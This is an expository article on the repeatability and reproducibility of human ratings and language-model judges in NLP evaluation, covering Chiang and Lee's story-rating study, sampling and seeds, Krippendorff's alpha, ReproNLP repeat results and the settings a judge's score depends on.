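# Reproducibility and explanations in evaluation by language models and by people

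## Human raters, language-model judges and the measures of repeatability

In human evaluation of text, people read pieces of writing and score them. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, depend on it because automatic formulas are poor at measuring whether a story is coherent or a summary is faithful to its source. Since about 2023, many of them have given the same questions to a large language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives, and used its answers as scores. A model in this role is called a judge, and the person it replaces is called a rater. Judges are cheaper and faster than raters. Their advocates also say that a judge, unlike a panel of people, can be rerun under identical settings, and that it will produce explanations for its scores. Testing those two claims requires understanding how a judge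 arrives at a score and what it means for a score to repeat.

### One evaluation done twice

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave people and models the same task. They took 200 short writing prompts from an online forum and, for each prompt, one story by a forum user and one by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They cut every story to under 150 words. Three certified English teachers, paid $140 per 200 stories, read all the fragments in an online form, one to a page. They rated each fragment from 1 to 5 on its grammar, how well its sentences fit together, how enjoyable it was and how relevant it was to the prompt. The grammar question was "How grammatically correct is the text of the story fragment?"

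The models received the same instructions, stories and questions as plain text. They replied in sentences because they had no boxes to tick, so Chiang and Lee had to extract a number from each reply. Their rule deleted stock phrases such as "1-5", "out of 5" and "/5", then took the first number left. Without the deletions, a reply that mentioned the scale before the score would have counted as a 1. The rule can still misread a reply. In one reply, ChatGPT repeated that 1 was the lowest score before giving a 5, and the rule, which Chiang and Lee wrote for the other models, would have recorded a 1. Parsing is therefore part of the measurement, and two teams with the same model and prompt can report different scores because they parse the replies differently.

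For each story and question, the three teachers gave three ratings, and Chiang and Lee collected three replies from each model except ChatGPT, where a query limit allowed only one. They averaged the teachers' and the models' ratings over the 200 stories of each kind. The table gives the mean ratings from the teachers and from two OpenAI models of the time, with human-written stories before the slash and GPT-2 stories after it.

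| | Grammar | Cohesiveness | Enjoyment | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.29 / 3.19 | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.35 / 2.38 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 4.40 / 4.02 |
| ChatGPT | 3.83 / 2.98 | 3.55 / 2.48 | 2.44 / 1.59 | 3.29 / 2.02 |

The teachers and both models rated the human-written stories higher on every question. Two weaker models showed no clear preference. Newer models have long since surpassed all four, so the results are out of date. But the procedure is still the usual one, and so is Chiang and Lee's argument that language-model judges are more reproducible than people.

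In other evaluations, a rater or judge chooses between two texts. In MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, the rater or judge reads two conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. For most of these questions, *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) used a prompt that tells the judge to give a short explanation and then a verdict, written as A, B or, for a tie, C so that a program can find it. The result is then a count of wins instead of an average.

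### How a judge writes its answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates a single step with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all four, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

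The program then has to choose one word. The common method, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, is to generate a random number and use it to pick a word according to its probability. If the number is between 0 and 1, anything below 0.44 gives "all", anything from 0.44 to 0.77 gives "the", and so on. The program adds the chosen word to the text, the network computes new probabilities for the longer text, in which "the" now has 0.77, and the program draws again. It produces the whole reply this way, so each draw depends on all the text before it.

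The temperature setting flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator and so determines the numbers it produces.

A judge's score is one of these tokens. Suppose its reply so far reads "I would rate the story as a", and the next token is 3 with probability 0.3, 4 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.1. Ten runs will probably return a mixture of scores, although neither the judge nor the story has changed. A researcher who can see the probabilities can calculate a score from them instead of drawing a token. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares two ways to do this. The mode is the most probable score, here 4. The mean weights each score by its probability, here 0.3 × 3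 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Unlike the mode, it distinguishes a 4 that was nearly a 3 from a 4 that was nearly a 5.

Each token depends on the earlier ones, so it matters whether the score or the explanation comes first. ChatGPT's replies to Chiang and Lee mostly began with the score. A typical one rated the grammar of a story "as a 4" and then mentioned "a few minor errors and awkward phrasings". A written explanation that follows the score cannot have influenced it. The MT-Bench prompt asks for the explanation first, so the explanation can affect the verdict. A chance choice of word early in the explanation can also affect the verdict, because it changes the probabilities of everything after it.

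### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

NLP researchers have never agreed on what "reproducibility" and related terms mean. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) found many definitions in use, some of them directly opposed, and proposed adopting the standard ones from metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability is the closeness of results when someone measures the same thing again within a short time and under the same conditions, which include the procedure, operator, instrument and place. Reproducibility is the closeness of results when at least one condition has changed. Both are matters of degree, and neither means much unless the researcher lists which conditions stayed the same and which changed.

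Belz illustrates the terms with an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. In 2021 a staff member weighed it twice on a pocket scale, which showed 87.47 and 87.37 grams, and twice on a bench scale, which showed 88.1 grams both times. Readings from the same scale agree to within a tenth of a gram, while readings from different scales differ by about seven tenths. A 1991 record gives 92 grams, but conservators cleaned off dirt and corrosion that year, so the object itself had changed by 2021.

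Software results also vary between repeated runs more often than one might expect. Belz also collected eight results for one program that grades language learners' essays, using a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. One researcher ran the original code with the original seed in two software environments and got 0.680 in one and 0.722 in the other. In many NLP papers, a difference of 0.042 would count as an impressive improvement.

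The closest thing to repeatability in rating is self-agreement, which is how consistently one rater or judge rates the same items. Agreement between raters belongs under reproducibility, since the operator has changed. Three teachers may each be consistent and still differ because they hold different standards. One of Chiang and Lee's teachers, for example, did not regard punctuation errors as grammar errors. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks sometimes include several people's ratings of the same text but no repeat ratings by the same person. The data sets that researchers usually test judges against therefore lack a measure of human self-agreement.

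Validity is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure, which is different from repeatability and reproducibility. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy, someone who weighs 70 kilos will see 72 every morning, so the scale is perfectly repeatable. The scale at the gym shows 70, so the result does not reproduce on another instrument. The reading of 72 is also wrong, and weighing again on the same scale would not reveal the error.

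A judge or rater with constant severity, meaning one that consistently scores lower than some reference, can still be used to compare systems. ChatGPT's enjoyment ratings for the human-written stories averaged 2.44 against the teachers' 3.78, but it also rated those stories above GPT-2's. Chiang and Lee conclude that comparisons between systems are meaningful as long as the same evaluator scores them all.

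Repeatable scores can still rank texts wrongly if the error differs from text to text. For example, a scoring method might consistently favour longer texts. Alghamdi and Alghizzi (2026), in *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, reviewed 52 studies in which language models scored or commented on the work of second-language learners. They warn that a model may match the pattern of human scores while relying on other cues, such as the length of a text or the sophistication of its vocabulary. They therefore consider agreement with raters necessary but not sufficient for validity. They also ask for consistency across prompts, repeated runs and model versions, which a single comparison with human scores cannot establish.

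### Values, findings and conclusions

A researcher who reports having reproduced a study may mean its values, its findings or its conclusions, a distinction that Cohen, Xia and colleagues draw in *Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing* (2018). A value is a number, and a finding is a relation between values, such as one system scoring higher than another. A conclusion is a broader statement that researchers draw from their findings, and two teams can draw different conclusions from the same findings. *Epistemic Parity* (2022), a study of privacy-protected data, defines a finding more strictly, as resting on a comparison that is either true or false. A vague phrase such as "a strong correlation" therefore needs a numerical threshold before anyone can check it.

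When Chiang and Lee had other teachers repeat the ratings in their experiment, the scores changed, but the teachers still distinguished human-written stories from GPT-2's. The first teachers had rated all the GPT-2 stories before the human-written ones. After reviewers asked why, Chiang and Lee hired three other teachers and shuffled the stories. The mean for cohesiveness rose from 4.29 to 4.35 for the human-written stories and from 3.19 to 3.49 for GPT-2's, so the human-written stories still scored higher. On grammar, their lead almost disappeared, going from 3.76 against 3.56 to 3.89 against 3.88. The other three questions still supported the conclusion that expert readers can tell the two kinds of story apart.

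Even when a score is reproduced almost exactly, the comparison it supported may weaken. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, reran several programs that score machine translations by comparing them with a reference translation. For one of these programs, BaryScore, its developers had reported an average correlation with human ratings of 0.747 on a 2015 data set, and Chen and colleagues got 0.748. But MoverScore, an older program for which BaryScore's developers had reported 0.698, reached 0.735 in the rerun. After similar results elsewhere, Chen and colleagues could not conclude that the newer programs were better than the older ones.

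How repeatable a judge's scores must be depends on whether its user relies on the ranking or on the scores themselves. A researcher choosing between two systems can accept scores that vary a little, provided the better system still scores higher, but an examiner applying a pass mark needs the scores themselves to be repeatable.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the ratings match. But ratings can also match by chance. If two raters label summaries "good" or "bad", and each says "good" 95% of the time without reading them, both will say "good" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the summaries and "bad" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5% by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out in this example that two real raters who also say "good" 95% of the time and agree on 90% of the summaries have done slightly worse than chance,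 so the 90% is no evidence of shared judgment.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect by chance, the average distance between two ratings picked at random from the whole pool. Alpha is 1 when every rating of an item matches and 0 when the ratings match no better than chance. It drops below 0 when the ratings of one item differ more than randomly paired ratings would. In the example above, Dₒ is 0.10 and Dₑ is 0.095, so alpha is about −0.05. Had the raters used the two labels equally often, Dₑ would have been 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would have given an alpha of 0.80. That figure happens to be the conventional threshold for good agreement.

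How distance is calculated depends on the scale. For plain labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For numbers with equal steps, the distance is the squared difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. For ranked categories whose steps may be unequal, such as a 1–5 rating, the distance grows with the number of ratings in the pool that fall between the two.

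Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. One of the weaker models in Chiang and Lee's experiment, text-curie-001, gave the same cohesiveness rating in all three replies for 47.5% of the human-written stories, while the three teachers all agreed on only 27%. Yet alpha was 0.01 for the model and 0.32 for the teachers. The model's ratings clustered around 2.8 whatever the story. If four in five ratings were a 3 and the rest a 2, three independent draws would match about 52% of the time, so chance alone could explain the 47.5%. Haldar and Hockenmaier found a similar gap between raw and corrected agreement among the human raters of MT-Bench, whose agreement was 0.827 measured as accuracy and 0.478 as alpha.

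Alpha can measure a single rater's self-agreement or the agreement between different raters, and the value alone does not show which. For the relevance of human-written stories, Chiang and Lee report an alpha of 0.71 for text-davinci-003 and 0.05 for the teachers, in the same column. These values are not directly comparable, because the first measures agreement between three replies by one model and the second measures agreement between three people. A fair comparison would have the same teachers rate the stories again after a delay, or would compare three different models with the three teachers.

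The intraclass correlation and ordinary correlation are also common in this literature. The intraclass correlation suits continuous scores and is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Ordinary correlation measures only whether scores rise and fall together, so it ignores differences in severity. If a judge scored every text exactly one point lower today than yesterday, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly. Alpha would reflect the shift, so it is a better measure of whether the judge reproduced its scores.

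The case for using language-model judges depends on whether they give the same score when they rate the same text again, and whether their explanations fit their scores.

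## How well human evaluations can be repeated

The consistency of a language model judge across repeated runs should be compared with that of human evaluations. Before 2020, NLP researchers rarely repeated human evaluations. Much of what they have learned since comes from ReproHum, a project in which laboratories in several countries rerun published human evaluations, and ReproNLP, the yearly event where they report the results. The organisers originally planned for two laboratories to repeat each evaluation independently. They wanted a balanced set of evaluations, with small and large panels, easy and demanding tasks, and raters with and without training or expertise, to see which of these properties make results easier to reproduce.

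### How many evaluations could be repeated

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe their search for human evaluations to repeat. They searched one leading conference and one journal for papers from 2018 to 2022 containing the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. They removed 61, most because the papers reported no new human evaluation, and a few because repeating the evaluation would have cost more than $2,000 in payments to raters or needed specialists such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

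The team then wrote to the authors about all 116 papers and received replies about 45. For 20 of these, the authors could supply enough to continue. Many of the other authors had been graduate students who had since moved on and had not kept their files. The 20 papers contained 28 experiments, eight of which still lacked basic details after further rounds of questions. That left 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher estimate of about 20% with the authors' help, because it counts every paper whose authors sent the minimum needed to attempt a repeat.

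They also checked the 5% figure on 20 other randomly chosen papers, which contained 26 experiments. Only one paper provided both the texts that raters saw and the form they filled in. The number of raters was clear for 14 of the 26 experiments, the definitions of the qualities to rate for five, and the instructions for three. For only one experiment was it clear whether raters had any training.

The organisers chose six experiments with complete information for the first round, but found flaws in five of them, including script errors, reporting mistakes and manual intervention by researchers while an experiment was running. They gave up strict repetition and decided to correct and standardise each experiment first, then have two laboratories run the same version. Where a detail of the original remained unclear, they agreed on a solution that both laboratories used.

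Most of these obstacles come from poor record-keeping and have little to do with human judgment. An evaluation by a language model also cannot be rerun if nobody published the prompt.

### Measuring how far a score moves

ReproNLP measures the movement of a single score with a version of the coefficient of variation, which Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, defines. The ordinary coefficient is the standard deviation of a set of scores divided by their mean. It expresses spread as a share of the typical score, which allows comparison between different scales. A repeat usually provides only two or three scores, and such small samples tend to understate the spread, so Belz adds two corrections:

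CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × (s / c₄) / |m|

In this formula, n is the number of scores, s is their standard deviation and m is their mean. The value of c₄ depends on n and is 0.798 for two scores. If the rating scale does not start at zero, the researcher first subtracts the scale's lowest value from every score.

Yao and colleagues (2022) built a program that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Five raters scored its output for readability from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.71. Another laboratory repeated the evaluation with five raters and got 3.85. On a scale shifted to start at zero, these averages become 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28. The standard deviation of two scores is their difference divided by √2, here 0.608. Dividing by 0.798 to correct for having only two scores gives 0.762, and dividing this by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of 0.232. Multiplying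 by 1 + 1/8, another correction for the small sample, and then by 100 to get a percentage gives 26.14.

With only two scores, the constants almost cancel out, so the coefficient is nearly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their mean. Belz, Thomson and colleagues report this pair of scores in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (2025). They call values up to about 10 good, values from 10 to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. For automatic metrics, only values below 1 are good.

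One weakness of the coefficient, which matters for reading the results below, is that it grows as scores approach the bottom of the scale. If the two averages had been 2.36 and 1.50, the gap would still have been 0.86 points, but the coefficient would have been 92.

This measure also ignores the order of the systems. In the repeat of Yao and colleagues' evaluation, an older program's score fell from 4.08 to 3.14, and the score for human-written questions fell from 4.95 to 4.38. The new raters scored everything lower, but the three systems stayed in the same order. ReproNLP therefore also reports the share of system pairs ranked in the same order in both evaluations.

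### Which findings survived

The earliest repeats, from events between 2020 and 2022, gave discouraging results. In the collection Belz and colleagues assembled in 2023, the coefficient ranged from 6.11, for a choice between two labels, to 72.34, for the strength of a preference between two texts. Where they could compare how systems ranked, no repeat reproduced the original ranking on every criterion, although the ranking held on three individual criteria.

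By 2025 ReproNLP had results for 26 evaluations, each covering one quality on one data set. By the organisers' standard, eight have a good coefficient, 13 a medium one and five a poor one. The table shows the six from the 2025 edition, which is probably the last. Two of these were repeated twice and the other four once.

| What raters did | Mean coefficient | Pairs of systems in the original order |
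|---|---|---|
| Picked the most and least informative of four summaries | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Picked the paraphrase closest in meaning to a text | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Rated readability from 1 to 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Rated preservation of meaning from 0 to 100 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Picked the better of two summaries | 33.89 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Marked definitions as containing an error or not | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

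In the evaluation in the last row, two raters used the internet to check scientific definitions from three programs. The original evaluation found errors that both raters agreed on in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions, while the repeat found them in 57%, 51% and 54%. One program therefore seemed four times as error-prone as another in the original, but the three hardly differed in the repeat. In the evaluation of meaning on a 0–100 scale, the system that originally ranked first was last in the repeat.

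Belz and colleagues looked for properties that the more reproducible evaluations share. Larger panels usually had lower coefficients, and all but one of the evaluations with seven or more raters had a coefficient below 23. The two worst results came from tasks in which raters counted things, such as redundancies in a text. Evaluations that compared texts with each other were somewhat more reproducible than those that rated texts one at a time, with average coefficients of 16.35 and 23.06. These are tendencies among a few dozen evaluations that also differ in other ways, so they do not establish causes.

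Comparisons are also more reproducible partly because of how the task is designed. In the two most reproducible evaluations of 2025, every vote for one text was a vote against another, so the systems' scores had to add up to about zero. A more severe panel could not have lowered all the scores, as one did with the children's questions. This is a good reason to use comparisons when a researcher only wants to know which system is better, but it does not show whether people would agree on how good either system is.

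### Why repeated evaluations differ

A new panel brings new standards, but raters within a panel can differ more than the averages of two panels do. Atanasova and colleagues (2020) asked three people to rank three explanations of a fact-check, one written by a person and two by programs, by how well they covered the important points. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated this with three doctoral students. The average rank of the human-written explanations moved only from 1.48 to 1.58, while the three original raters had individually given them average ranks of 1.21, 1.50 and 1.74. Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low both times (0.26 in the original and 0.35 in the repeat), but the overall order of the three kinds of explanation was the same.

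Some of the difference between those raters comes from how often they used ties, which the instructions allowed, and has little to do with the explanations. Without ties, a rater's average ranks for the three kinds of explanation must add up to 6. They add up to 5.74 for one original rater and only 3.97 for another, so the second must have given many ties. The use of ties also affected an evaluation of fluency in which raters could judge two texts equally good. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports that the original participants did so in 33–40% of comparisons. Participants in the repeat by Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, *ReproHum #0927-03*, did so in 19–23%. Only two of the four original findings held up in that repeat, and a second repeat by another laboratory confirmed the same two.

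Evaluators can also change between sessions as they gain practice or grow tired, and the order of the texts can affect them too. A repeat with a new panel cannot separate these effects from the change of people. When Chiang and Lee replaced their English teachers, for instance, they also shuffled the stories. ReproHum's organisers could not always find out whether the original order had been random, even after writing to the authors. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses a better design for studying practice, comparing the labels that the same people gave to the same texts before and after the main body of work.

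Raters who read the same instructions can still disagree when a criterion is vague. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), two people judged whether an AI companion's new statement about itself added anything to its earlier ones, and they agreed on 58 of 100 pairs. Nobody tried a different wording, so it is unclear how much a better definition would have helped. Yao and colleagues' definition of readability has a more obvious defect, because it requires language to be both grammatically correct and clear. A rater who finds a question grammatically correct but confusing has to decide which requirement matters more.

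Papers still leave out many details of their human evaluations, so anyone repeating one has to guess. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer texts, and checked each for 20 details that someone might need to repeat the evaluation. The median paper reported seven. About half included the guidelines for raters, and 77% gave the number of raters. The review counted any mention of a detail, however incomplete, so these figures are generous.

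*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a broader survey, which used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers reported how they recruited people for 90.4% of the tasks and released guidelines for 34.1%, but whether those people had training was reported for only 18.7%. Reporting has improved since 2018, though more slowly after 2022. It is consistently worse when people evaluate a model's output than when they build a data set. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want similar reporting standards for language models that do these tasks, covering the exact version, the prompt and the sampling settings.

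A repeat may differ from the original because somebody made a mistake. The raw answers from Atanasova and colleagues' evaluation survive, but the script that turned them into scores is lost. Two laboratories recalculated the averages from those answers, and their results differed from the published figures and from each other. Repeats can also contain errors, so a failed repeat does not by itself show that the original was wrong.

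### Raters' agreement with themselves

Researchers seldom measure raters' self-agreement, and the few available figures vary enormously with the task.

*Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports agreement near the top of the range. One specialist marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which legal formulas recur, and so analysed the same phrases again weeks or months later, with no record of the earlier decisions. The two analyses agreed on 99.30% of parts of speech, 99.65% of grammatical relations and 100% of the links between words. The author considers this an upper bound, because repeated formulas are the easiest text to annotate consistently. Grammar also has firmer rules than there are for judging the quality of a story.

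*VariErr NLI* (2024) used a more ambiguous task. Four people read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. When they later reviewed their own labels and reasons, at least one of them considered a label they had given wrong for 188 of the 500 pairs. The researchers had picked pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the rate would be lower for ordinary sentences. Reviewing an old answer is also different from answering again without seeing it.

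Neither figure says how often a person who gives a story 4 out of 5 today would do so next month.

### Judges as a check on conflicting repeats

When two repeats of an evaluation contradict each other, a third human panel could help settle the matter, but it costs money. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, tried language models as judges instead. They took three published evaluations, each with one repeat that had agreed with the original and one that had not. For each evaluation, they assembled groups of freely available models, with as many models in a group as there had been human raters, and gave them the raters' instructions with as few changes as possible. They ran every prompt with three seeds and averaged the results.

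All twelve groups of judges agreed with the original evaluation and the repeat that matched it. The clearest case was an evaluation by Feng and colleagues (2021), in which four people rated how informative summaries of meetings were. The original scores of the seven systems had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores from one repeat and 0.01 with those from the other. The nine groups of judges that scored these summaries had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with the original and −0.15 to 0.06 with the deviating repeat. Huidrom and Belz suspect a programming error in the deviating repeat, since even an unusual panel should not produce scores unrelated to everyone else's.

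In Puduppully and Lapata's (2021) evaluation of basketball reports, a program that fills in templates came last for both coherence and repetition, but one repeat of the evaluation put it first. That repeat's scores therefore correlated negatively with the original ones, at −0.57 and −0.62. Huidrom and Belz suggest that the cause was an accidental change of sign in the calculation. But that would also have reversed the order of the other four systems, which mostly stayed the same. The results for grammar were less clear, and the judges' correlations with the original were lower, at 0.70 and 0.83.

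This evidence is weaker than the number of groups suggests. The nine groups in the first case were different combinations of the same six models, so their judgements were not independent. One of the seven "systems" was also a set of human-written summaries, which the judges, the original raters and the agreeing repeat all rated far above the rest. Without these summaries, the judges' correlations with the original, recalculated from the published averages, fall to between 0.21 and 0.57, while the agreeing human repeat still correlates at 0.88. The judges confirmed that the human-written summaries were better than the programs' summaries, but were much less help in ranking the programs.

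ReproNLP adopted the method in 2025 for three evaluations with conflicting results. The judges found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the scientific definitions, which supports the order found in the original evaluation. They also agreed with the original evaluation and one of its two repeats on which of two summarisers was better. Their results on the preservation of meaning were inconclusive, since they agreed with the original evaluation on 10 of 15 pairs of systems and with the repeat on nine.

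Belz and colleagues caution that an outvoted panel may have done its work properly but consisted of unusual people. Huidrom and Belz argue that language model judges may come closer to the average opinion because they are trained on the writing of many people. But models trained on similar text can also share a bias, which would make their agreement misleading. The method is most useful for finding repeat evaluations whose calculations should be rechecked.

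### What disagreement can tell a researcher

Defenders of human evaluation can accept all these figures and still object to treating every disagreement as a defect. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. A text may be ambiguous, or more than one answer may be correct. A doctor can truthfully rate a medical explanation as clear while a patient truthfully rates it as baffling, and whoever wrote it needs to know that. Averaging their ratings to a 3 hides the difference, as does using a model judge that gives a 3 every time.

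However, much of the variation in *VariErr NLI* that had looked like a range of legitimate readings was error, which a second review removed. After people had reviewed their own labels, they reviewed their colleagues' labels and rejected some for 258 of the 500 pairs. Many more pairs then had a single remaining label.

Fabbri and colleagues (2021) got a similar improvement in *SummEval*, a collection of rated news summaries that researchers often use to test judges. Agreement was 0.492 among crowd workers and 0.413 among experts. The experts' agreement rose to 0.713 after a second round, in which they could see each other's scores and re-examined ratings far from those of their colleagues. Experts can therefore settle their differences, but a new panel working independently might well start again near 0.413.

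Clear criteria help even when raters work independently. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues had people extract details from papers this way, agreement (alpha) exceeded 0.8 for facts that papers state outright, such as payment, compared with an average of 0.585 across all categories. Disagreement was concentrated in questions that required interpretation, such as whether the raters counted as experts. Training also has limits. Mei and colleagues trained three assistants for three weeks to answer similar questions. On yes-or-no questions, the assistants then matched the lead authors 81% of the time, or 0.51 after correcting for chance.

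How much training evaluators should get depends on whose opinion the researcher wants. People who check summaries for factual errors should learn a common standard. But if the researcher wants to know whether ordinary readers enjoy a story, training evaluators to agree would make them less like ordinary readers. Their scores would be more reproducible but would no longer measure ordinary readers' enjoyment.

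## What must be held fixed for a judge to return the same score

Chiang and Lee proposed language-model judges partly because human evaluations are hard to repeat. Researchers can rarely hire the same people twice, they argued, and people who have already done a task will probably answer differently the next time. If researchers instead use a language model and report the model, the seed and the decoding settings, such as temperature, that control how it chooses each token, another team is more likely to get the same result. But they cautioned that companies update their models, and that nobody can repeat an evaluation once the version it used is no longer accessible.

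### What the 2023 experiment tested

Chiang and Lee had four models rate the stories. They loaded T0, which has 13 billion parameters, into their own software. They sent the stories to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-curie-001 through the company's application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to a model on the company's computers. They used ChatGPT through its website, where they could not choose the temperature or any other decoding setting.

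A judge can be very inconsistent if its random numbers are not fixed. When each reply used new random draws, the three ratings from text-davinci-003 were identical for 35% to 68.5% of the stories, depending on the question and on who had written the stories. T0's three ratings were identical for only 4% to 10%. They matched less often than the ratings of three different teachers in seven of the eight combinations of question and type of story, and T0's alpha was lower than the teachers' in five of the eight.

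Chiang and Lee then varied the instructions and the temperature for text-davinci-003. One version of the instructions began by telling the model it was a human worker hired to rate the story, and another ended by asking it to explain its decision. The table gives the mean ratings for human-written stories before the slash and for GPT-2 stories after it.

| | Grammar | Cohesiveness | Enjoyment | Relevance |
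|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 4.40 / 4.02 |
| With the "human worker" sentence | 4.29 / 4.01 | 4.60 / 4.27 | 4.05 / 3.87 | 4.55 / 4.25 |
| With a request to explain | 4.24 / 4.05 | 4.61 / 4.32 | 4.15 / 3.98 | 4.35 / 4.03 |
| Original instructions, temperature 0 | 4.07 / 3.99 | 4.49 / 4.09 | 3.95 / 3.82 | 4.32 / 3.92 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 shifted the average scores by at most 0.17 points, and changing the instructions shifted them by at most 0.23. The human-written stories scored higher in every version, so Chiang and Lee concluded that comparisons remain meaningful as long as the instructions stay the same. The size of their lead was much less stable, and on grammar it was 0.28 points with the "human worker" sentence but 0.08 at temperature 0.

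Relative to the spread of its ratings, text-davinci-003 was no steadier under new instructions than the human evaluation was with new people. Its largest shift on this measure was 0.42 of a standard deviation, in the enjoyment of human-written stories after the request to explain. The largest between the two panels of teachers was 0.35, in the grammar of GPT-2's stories. The judge's averages moved less in points than the teachers' averages, which moved by up to 0.36 when the teachers were replaced and the stories shuffled, but the judge also used much less of the scale.

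None of these tests repeated a run with everything held fixed, including the seed. They measure how far scores depend on the settings but do not test the claim about repeatability. Chiang and Lee could not have followed their own advice about seeds for the OpenAI models. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023, ten months after Chiang and Lee submitted their paper, and according to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), it worked only with two newer models. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 and text-curie-001 in January 2024. Of the four judges, only T0 could be run again today under the original settings.

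### Three premises

Spelled out, the argument that another team can reproduce a judge's score has three premises:

1. The score is a function of the model's weights, the input text, the decoding rule, the random numbers and the computer's arithmetic.
2. A researcher can record each of these and hold it fixed.
3. Another team can obtain all of them.

If all three are true, the other team will get the same score.

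"Function" has its mathematical meaning in the first premise: the same inputs always give the same output. This is true of a language model on a computer, provided the list is complete. The seed fixes the random numbers. The arithmetic belongs on the list because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the chosen token. One item is missing, which is the parser, the program that finds the score in the reply:

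reply = model(weights, input, decoding rule, random numbers, arithmetic)

score = parser(reply)

A researcher can also use this reasoning to find out why two runs gave different scores. At least one item on the list must have changed, and checking the items one at a time will eventually show which. The researcher can't do this when a teacher gives the same story a 3 in March and a 4 in April. Matching scores are weaker evidence about the settings, because a five-point scale has so few values that quite different settings can all produce a 4.

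Chiang and Lee's second argument for judges is that the order of the stories cannot affect the scores when each story is sent in a separate request, because the judge has no access to the others. People compare each text with those they have already read. The teachers said they needed about five to ten stories to settle on a standard, so they judged the first few differently from the rest. With a judge, a researcher can rescore a few doubtful stories, or add another system's stories a month later, without repeating the whole evaluation. Repeating it is also cheap. Chiang and Lee paid less than $5 for text-davinci-003 to do work for which each teacher received $140.

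The researcher has to choose to send each story in a separate request, however. If a program sends the stories one after another in a single conversation, or several in one prompt, the earlier stories become part of the input for the later ones. Chiang and Lee also acknowledge that some researchers may want an evaluator who compares stories. A teacher who has read 50 stories knows what a typical one looks like, while a judge that receives one story at a time has to rely on its prompt and training for a standard.

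### What a full specification contains

Chiang and Lee recommended naming the model, seed and decoding settings, but other factors also determine a score. A complete specification has about ten items.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact file of weights, since developers often release several under similar names |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits for each weight; compressing a model from 16 bits to 4 changes its calculations |
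| Chat template | The markers that a program puts around each turn of a conversation before the model receives it |
| System prompt | Any standing instructions that come before the user's text, including those that a provider adds out of sight |
| Prompt | Every character, including spaces and line breaks |
| Decoding settings | The temperature, any limit on which tokens the program may draw, the maximum length and, on newer models, the amount of reasoning |
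| Seed | The number itself and whether the program resets it for each text |
| Serving software | The name and version of the program that runs the model, and of the libraries that it uses |
| Hardware | The type and number of processors, and their drivers |
| Parser | The code that extracts the score, with its rules for refusals and unusual answers |

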